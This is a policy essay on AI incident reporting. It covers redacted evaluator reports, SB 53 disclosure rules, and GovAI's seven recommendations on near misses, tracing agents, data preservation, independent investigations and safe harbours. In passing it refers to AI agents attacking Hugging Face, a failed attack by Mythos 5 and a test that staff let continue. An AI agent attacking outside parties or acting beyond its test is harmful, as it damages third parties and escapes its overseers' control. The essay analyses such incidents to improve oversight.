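In November 2026 METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in its assessment of the company. A UK parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. Readers of a report redacted in this way can see the evaluator's conclusions but have little means of testing them, and they can't tell whether the missing passages would help an attacker or merely embarrass the company.

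Under SB 53, a developer that removes something from a document the law requires it to publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The rule covers only those documents, but it would be useful for outside assessments too. A reader could learn, for instance, that a missing page contained instructions for bypassing a safeguard, and a regulator or parliamentary committee could then read the page in private and judge whether the description was fair.

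### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report such incidents, that independent people investigate them, or that the industry learns from them. It recommends that lawmakers:

1. make near misses reportable
2. include incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
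4. require more reliable ways of tracing agents' actions to their source
5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The recommendations on near misses and internal use would close the gaps that mattered most in July. Mythos 5's attack would be reportable even though it failed, and OpenAI's duty to report would not depend on whether some of its agents ran on a commercial model. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which knew that agents had attacked it but did not know whose they were.

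**Data preservation** is probably the easiest of the other proposals to justify. OpenAI's outside investigators lacked exact times for most actions, part of the record was lost when sandboxes restarted, and they could not run the main model. A rule for tests of powerful agents could require timestamps for every action and a copy of the log that the agents cannot reach. It could also require the developer to store the exact model and test environment securely, so that authorised investigators can replay the incident. The rule should also cover alerts, staff messages and decisions to continue a test, because even a complete transcript would not show why people let the agents carry on.

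Privacy is a much weaker objection to keeping test records than to keeping customers' conversations, because most test material comes from the developer's own agents and exercises. Lawmakers could therefore require developers to keep test records for a year without requiring the same for ordinary chats. Storage would cost money, and stored models would need protection from theft, but a company running thousands of agents can probably afford to keep their records.

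An independent investigator with a legal mandate would not need an invitation, as a voluntary inquiry does, and could ask why staff let the test of 27 June continue. The EU already has a partial basis for such investigations, since the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. But GovAI points out that the EU's reporting rules do not require an outside investigation.

A mandate could also slow an inquiry. OpenAI agreed terms within days with outsiders, who published their findings about four weeks later. Under a compulsory scheme, company lawyers might contest each request, as they already contest the scope of the AI Act. Few people outside the big developers have the skills for this work, and some of them depend on those developers for access to models. A workable rule might reserve compulsory investigations for serious cases, let a public body choose and pay the investigators,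 and require a short factual report within about six weeks. Deeper questions about training and management could wait for a second report.

The evidence for safe harbours is the weakest, which is a reason to pilot them, as GovAI proposes. The Uber and Cruise crashes do not show whether legal protection makes companies more open. A safe harbour might not have helped the Philadelphia police much, because most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the false tip.

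A safe harbour could reduce penalties for a developer that reports early, preserves its records and cooperates, and could stop plaintiffs from using the report as an admission. Under the Code, a report is already not an admission of wrongdoing, but a voluntary code cannot bind a court. The protection should not cover the underlying logs and emails, because a company could then stop plaintiffs from using damaging evidence by attaching it to a report. With that limit, Hugging Face could still prove its losses in court, and a developer that filed a false report would still risk prosecution.
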